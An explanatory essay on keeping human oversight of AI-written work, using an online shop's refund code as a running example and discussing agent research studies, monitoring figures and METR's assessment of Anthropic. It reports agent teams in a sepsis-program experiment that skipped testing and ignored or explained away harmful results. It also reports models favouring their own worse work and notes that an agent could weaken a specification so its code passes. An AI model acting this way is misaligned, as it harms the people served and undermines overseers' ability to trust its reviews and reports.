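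Using a different company's model to review the work should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. But it also found more similar errors among more accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), so the benefit of mixing companies may shrink as models improve.

A different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised judging model, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human markers sometimes disagreed with each other. None of these four studies measured code review, where the overlap could differ.

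*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This figure doesn't directly measure shared blind spots, because one product can use different models for writing and reviewing, and rival products can run the same model. Only 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests in the study had any detectable AI review.

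The shop can use its seeded defects to measure how much the AI's misses overlap with those of its human reviewers, who missed 14 out of 40. Say an AI reviewer checks the same 40 changes and misses 24 defects. If the misses were unrelated, people and the AI would both miss about eight of the same defects. If they both miss 13, the AI has found only one defect that people overlooked, even though it caught 40% of the total. A tool that catches only a quarter of the defects would be more useful if most of those were ones people miss.

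### Models that favour their own work

An AI reviewer may also choose the worse of two versions of a piece of work because it produced that version. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that also found that AI judges preferred their own text.

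This matters most when people correct an agent's work. If a developer repairs the refund code and the agent then reviews the repair, it may recommend restoring its own version. The shop could have a different model compare the two versions without telling it who wrote them. The shop should also require a person to approve any change that undoes a human correction.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

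Several agents working together may check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

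The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each would alone cost $108,000, which exceeds the total budget of $100,000. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see how far the agents would sacrifice safety to save money.

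With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so you can't predict the problem from how capable the model is.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Based on the logs, much of the problem appeared to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they saw a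 harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file. The shop could copy this by having one AI reviewer place complete test orders, from checkout to refund, and letting it block a merge. Otherwise, one agent could approve the refund module and another the checkout without either noticing that the two modules use different prices. The experiment used only Anthropic's models and forced a conflict between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

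### Helping people judge what they can't judge alone

A reviewer who would never find the voucher fault can confirm it in a minute once an AI has pointed it out. Scalable oversight is research on how AI can help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, and notes that discussion of scalable oversight has been largely theoretical so far.

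In critique, the method closest to code review, one model points out flaws in another's work and a person checks them. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. A third method divides a difficult task into parts small enough for a person to judge, but this can fail when each part looks right and the parts don't fit together correctly, as with the vouchers.

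Researchers use weak-to-strong supervision to study how people might oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, before the problem becomes urgent. They train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisors, and measure how much of its ability the strong model keeps despite the weaker model's mistakes.

Critique and debate depend on at least one model noticing the error, so both can fail when the models miss the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that people may defer more to AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to detect, just as models start making more of the same mistakes. Similar models may also gain less from training on one another's judgements.

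One possible safeguard is to look for contradictions, for instance by asking the same question in different words. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows that this kind of check fails when two models consistently make the same error. If both always treat the catalogue price as the price paid, however the question is worded, their answers won't contradict each other.

### Judging research proposals

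Research is harder to check than code because nobody can run a proposal to see whether it was a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

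The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%. Each model's score could be off by about ten points because there were so few pairs, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

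Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it must have got only about four of the other 18 right, while guessing would get about nine. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. An assistant that does this would favour a proposal that answers the question neatly over a more important one.

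The labels are experts' preferences, and the experts may have been wrong about which project would succeed. The human figure is also approximate. When Baig and colleagues used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. On either estimate, the best model did much worse than the researchers, so a company that lets AI choose its research projects has little evidence that AI would choose as its best people would.

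### Tests and proofs instead of reading

When people can say exactly what correct work looks like, a machine can check it, and they have less to read. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs two hours to read a 400-line change to the refund module. A test that simulates buying a jacket with a voucher and returning it, then compares the refund with the payment, may be ten lines long. If the reviewer reads the test and it passes, they know that the code handles that order correctly.

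A property-based test checks a general rule, such as "no refund exceeds what the customer paid", on many randomly generated orders, which can include cases nobody thought of. If one order in 20 uses a voucher, 100 random orders have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. But if the program that generates the orders never adds a voucher, even a million orders won't reveal a fault that occurs only with vouchers.

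A formal proof shows that code obeys a rule in every case. Somebody writes the rule in a precise mathematical language, and a person or an AI then writes the proof. A program called a proof checker, such as Lean, rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

People do have to read the rule, known as the specification, and the assumptions behind the proof. If the proof assumes that order records are accurate, but another program writes the wrong price into them, the refund will still be wrong. The specification can also be wrong, and code proven to follow it will then be wrong too. The table shows three rules the shop might write for a returned item.

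| Specification | Bad code that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The refund equals the catalogue price plus tax | Refunds €120 for a jacket bought for €60 |
| The refund never exceeds what the customer paid | Refunds nothing |
| Each refund equals what the customer paid | Pays the same refund twice |

The first rule repeats the agent's own mistake, which is likely if the agent writes both the code and the specification. The other two are true of a good refund system but leave something out. A better rule would require all the refunds for a returned item to add up to what the customer paid for it. Even that rule may be wrong if the shop keeps a fee for late returns, and only somebody who knows the shop's policy can tell.

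Someone who knows refunds should therefore write or approve the specification before the agent starts work. The shop can then test the specification by putting old faults, including the voucher fault, back into a copy of the code and confirming that the test or proof fails each time. It can also ask an AI to write the worst code that still satisfies the rule. If that code refunds nothing, for example, even a manager who couldn't follow the proof would see that the rule is wrong.

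Nobody can write a specification that identifies a promising research proposal, a clear help page or a feature worth building, so people still have to judge these directly. Where the shop does rely on specifications, it should put them in its strictest risk tier, because an agent that can't make its code pass could otherwise weaken the specification.

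## Telling real self-improvement from unread proposals

An AI system can propose improvements to itself for months without getting any better. The team running it may count proposals that nobody reads, or mistake a growing volume of code and experiments for progress. The team may also approve changes unread because an internal score went up, even if the rise was luck or the score measured the wrong thing. In each case, the oversight gap can widen while the dashboard shows steady success.

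### Two hundred proposals and eight changes

Suppose the online shop has an agent that answers customers' questions about returns and also proposes changes to its own instructions. It files 200 proposals a week. One employee reads 20 of them and adopts 8. The dashboard counts filed proposals, so it reports 200 improvements.

The progress shown on the dashboard depends only on how many proposals the agent files. It would double if the agent filed 400 next week, though the employee would still read only 20, and it would stay at 200 if the employee went on holiday and adopted none.

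Counting the eight adopted changes is better, but some may be useless or harmful. If one of them gives the agent a rule for reading dates, somebody should test it on new messages that contain dates before calling it an improvement.

The employee adopted 40% of the proposals she read. If she chose the 20 at random, about 72 of the 180 unread proposals were probably worth adopting too, and the shop may need a second reader. If she chose the most promising ones, the rest may be mostly junk, and the agent should file fewer. She can find out by choosing ten proposals at random each week and ten that look promising, then comparing how many she adopts from each group.

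After ten weeks, 1,800 proposals are waiting. If she reads the oldest first, the oldest unread one is nine weeks old. Deleting proposals automatically after 30 days would keep the backlog at roughly 800, but about 180 a week would then expire unread.

### The best of twenty

A team that relies on a score can fool itself even if the score measures the right thing. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions and all are equally good, so that each would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. It scores each version on 500 past questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

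*√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 1.8 percentage points*

If 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, some will score 78% and others 82% by chance. With independent errors, the best of the 20 scores will be on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, above the true accuracy. The shop adopts that version and records a rise from 80% to 83.3%, although nothing has improved.

The more versions it tries, the better the luckiest one looks.

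| Equally good versions tried | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% |
| 20 | 83.3% |
| 100 | 84.5% |
| 200 | 84.9% |

The best score so far would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, as it might in a project making real progress.

The errors are rarely independent, because all the versions answer the same 500 questions and an easy set raises all their scores. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the gain from luck shrinks to about 2.4 points.

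On a held-out test of 500 new questions, the winning version will score 80% on average, so the 3.3-point gain from luck disappears. But the held-out score has its own standard error of 1.8 points, so one test of this size can't reliably distinguish a real three-point gain from no gain. If the shop tested the old and new versions on separate sets of questions, it would need about 2,600 questions in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. It would generally need fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

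The shop also has to run the held-out test only on the winner. If it scores all 20 versions on the new questions and adopts the best, it repeats the first mistake.

The choice of test cases can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had gone off on a detour. Anthropic asked its models what to do next, and an AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results. A dashboard showing only the first would make the model appear to have better judgement than the researchers.

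### When the score hides the damage

A held-out test protects against luck, but it doesn't help if the team is measuring the wrong thing. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a medical research group's experiments with Pythia, a system that repeatedly refines its own prompts for detecting patients' symptoms. The brain fog that can follow Covid was present in 3% of cases, and the system reached 95% accuracy on this symptom without detecting it once.

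Out of 1,000 cases, 30 would involve brain fog. A system with these results misses all 30, wrongly flags about 20 others and gets the remaining 950 right. A system that always answered "no" would score 97%. Testing accuracy on held-out cases would have produced a similarly high score, because accuracy was the wrong measure. Anyone who asked how many real cases the system had found would have seen the problem without reading the prompt.

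The share of real cases that Pythia found swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next, and the swings were worst for the rarest symptom. CLAI tried adding a second AI agent to watch and correct the process, but that agent overcorrected and made the swings bigger. Letting the process finish and then having an agent choose the best round worked better. The chosen versions beat experts' word lists by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain.

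This remedy needs care because it involves choosing the best of many rounds, and the shop fooled itself by choosing the best of its 20 versions. CLAI calls for ways of choosing that don't rely only on scores from the development data. Until those exist, a team that copies the method should test the chosen round on cases it has never used.

Pythia degraded without anyone intending it to, which is a different problem from an agent finding a way to cheat. Someone who watches only the score cannot tell the two apart.

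A real gain on one test may also not carry over to the work it is meant to improve. Anthropic gave a group of agents a research problem in weak-to-strong supervision. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

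Agents may also be slow to notice that an approach has failed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that gave agents research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not see the papers, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with fruitless approaches where a person would have started over. Such agents, run in a loop overnight, could produce hundreds of experiments on an idea that should have been dropped after three.

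### Six proposals that people did read

Human review can work when an agent makes few enough proposals to read. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up one of Google's own software frameworks. The code had nearly 17,000 automatic tests. The company's engineers reviewed the results in the morning, released two optimisations and rejected four.

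The two changes they kept reduced the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the software load 21% faster. Anyone can check those numbers by timing the software again, so they are much better evidence of improvement than a count of proposals. The four rejections suggest that the engineers were using judgement. But Google published the account to promote a new model, and it covers only one night, so it can't show whether the engineers would still be reading proposals as closely after three months of nightly runs.

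The results are consistent with Bloomberg's experience of limiting Pomona to a few proposals a week.

A team can build some of this discipline into its tools. *The Proposal Queue Safety Net*, by IT Lackey, describes a queue for changes to the notes and skills that coding agents share. Until a person accepts a proposal, it has no effect and other agents can't find it in ordinary searches. The reviewer sees each proposal next to the current version and can reject it with a reason. By default, the queue archives unread proposals after 30 days. The reviewer can restore the old version after accepting a proposal.

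The design is sensible, though IT Lackey gives no results showing that it keeps bad notes out. The advice to set aside ten minutes for 20 proposals allows 30 seconds each, which is enough to review a sentence about date formats but not a new rule on refunds. The tool also attaches a confidence score to each proposal and suggests reading the high-scoring ones first. Those scores come from the same process that wrote the proposals, so a reviewer should sample some low-scoring ones too.

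One of its restrictions seems mistaken. A reviewer can accept many proposals with one command but can reverse them only one at a time. IT Lackey intends this to penalize careless approval, but it also delays the repair if somebody accepts 50 bad changes.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

AI developers run the largest self-improvement processes, and Anthropic publishes the most figures about its own. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

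Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Neither figure measures how much of the code somebody read or understood. If engineers spend the same number of hours on review as before and now merge eight times as much code, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, so some code is evidently still waiting for a reviewer.

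Researchers disagree about what so much code implies about the speed of research. Suppose an engineer spent half of each week coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. This argument appears in a discussion of an analysis by the researcher Thomas Kwa, whose colleagues don't all share his conclusions. If it holds, an eightfold increase in code would mean that the other work has sped up too, or that much of the code does less for each project than code used to.

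One participant in that discussion says their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones "about as often as before". If that means per month, the extra tests have gained nothing, but if it means per idea tested, the team is finding more good ones.

Staff estimates also have problems. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey as evidence about risk. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, criticised that survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

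In September, Anthropic began to publish a more direct measure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

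Anthropic produced the figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorting them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rater judged how automated it was. The figure therefore depends on an AI's reading of the records. A task also counts as AI-led whether its supervisor follows every step or only glances at the result before approving it.

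The oversight figures are more informative about human attention. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A second monitor checks agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so people may still read much of the same work in ordinary code review. Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends on how well the AI ranks them. Anthropic could test the ranking by having people read a random sample of the rest. If 300 random transcripts were all clean, the rate of serious problems would probably be below 1%, but with 100,000 transcripts a week, that could still mean up to about 1,000 serious problems each week.

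Understanding is harder to measure. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's account, but a comprehension audit could measure how many colleagues are in the same position.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR inside access to investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

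METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

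METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls that guess substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but the public is left relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress down, and that the released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump at Mythos with no lasting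 change of pace. The case for acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

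Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks contain problems whose answers a computer can check, the same kind that developers now train models to solve. Faster progress on such problems doesn't show that models are getting better at choosing research questions. METR agrees that the link between its scores and wider ability is uncertain. METR's finding still shows more than a count of output would, because a model that solves harder problems has improved at something.

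The assessment also shows how a company's summary can be less informative than its own data. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and thought it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

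METR's estimate measures how fast the models improved, not whether people understood the work behind them. If anything, it suggests that the work has become harder to understand. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves must be working.

Suppose half of past progress came from bigger training runs and half from better methods. If total progress doubles while training runs grow no faster, methods have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, a threefold gain requires about nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three. Her range therefore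 becomes four to nine times as much work. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work.

The estimate comes from a very simple model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. If the estimate is roughly right, a researcher who used to spend an hour checking each day's work now has about ten days' worth of work to check in that hour.

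### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Even so, the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This is a reason not to judge progress by the share of code that AI writes, since faster coding may change little if experiments, computing power or decisions limit the pace.

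On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, although the second sounds like a reversal. AI may now contribute a great deal to each new model while each further advance takes more work, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. And an executive explaining a run of releases has reasons to be less cautious than the people who write a safety report.

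Sources also define recursive self-improvement differently. In the article about Kavukcuoglu, it means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, reserves the term for a fully automated process with no human intervention. A lab could therefore truthfully claim to have recursive self-improvement in the first sense while denying that it has it in the second.

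About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Unlike Anthropic's share of merged code, this figure shows human involvement. But it doesn't show how well people understood the work, because a person can correct one function in a change without understanding the rest.

### Keeping the process honest

A team that wants to know whether its system is improving should report what happened to the proposals after the agent filed them. The shop's tenth-week report on its returns agent might look like this (the results are invented for illustration).

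| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals filed this week | 200 |
| Proposals read | 20 |
| Changes adopted | 8 |
| Adopted changes whose fix worked on new examples | 5 |
| Earlier changes reversed | 1 |
| Age of the oldest unread proposal | 9 weeks |
| Gain over the version from ten weeks ago, on new questions | 4 points, ± 2.4 |

Only the last row measures whether the agent has improved overall. It assumes the shop kept the old version and tested each version on 2,000 held-out questions. Most single changes are too small for such a test to detect, and two good changes can conflict, so the shop should test its changes together. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should choose the questions, and the agent should have no access to them.

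The shop should publish the age of the oldest unread proposal next to the gains, where managers will see it. This agent would have stopped filing proposals weeks ago under the shop's rule for pausing agents when work has waited too long.

It is easy to reverse a change to a sentence in a prompt, but much harder to reverse a change to a trained model. A developer can keep the previous model, but the faulty one may already have written code or produced training data for its successor. AISI points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation shapes the next more strongly. Developers therefore need a record of which model produced which data and code, or they won't know how much to undo.

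Outside evaluators can check claims that a company has reasons to exaggerate or play down. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI followed with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

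These evaluators rely on the companies they assess to give them access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR was at least free to tell readers when its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, and every agreement between an evaluator and a company should include that right.

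An embedded evaluator could also test human review directly, which METR's estimate of speed did not do. The evaluator could pick 20 adopted changes at random and ask the people who approved them to predict how the system would behave without each one. The company could publish the number who answered well without revealing research secrets.

The UK's AISI wants developers to adopt better practices before governments write them into formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee advanced systems. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a review just before release is too late for some of them. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements and plans to work out the new practices and controls with the companies. In its November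 primer, it adds that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. Even good procedures could then take longer than the gap between two models.

### Whether human review costs too much

Human review slows development, and people who want less of it can argue that the delay costs more than the errors it prevents. Anthropic, which has described its own reviewers as a bottleneck, explains the problem with Amdahl's law from computing. If review takes a share *r* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

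*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ s)*

If review takes 20% of the time and stays at the same speed while all other work becomes ten times faster, the whole process speeds up 3.6 times. Without review, it could speed up ten times. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output likewise grows far more when review speeds up along with coding.

Waiting for human review can do harm. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If someone had spent half an hour reading each fix, the review would have taken more than 400 hours, or ten working weeks, while customers kept running into the errors. For fixes like these, which a team can reverse and check against the error rate, reading a sample is probably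 enough.

The argument is much weaker for changes to how a company trains or evaluates its models. A training change can give a model a subtle bad habit that doesn't show up in an error rate. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Skipping review saves a company days, but any resulting harm may appear several models later, when it is hard to trace.

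Competition is the other reason companies give for not slowing down. Anthropic argues that slowing down would probably be good if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that one company slowing alone would mostly change who leads. That may be true of a general pause, but it is a poor reason to leave the riskiest changes unread, since they are a small part of the work. A developer also can't know whether it is ahead if it can't tell whether its latest model is better or only did better by chance.
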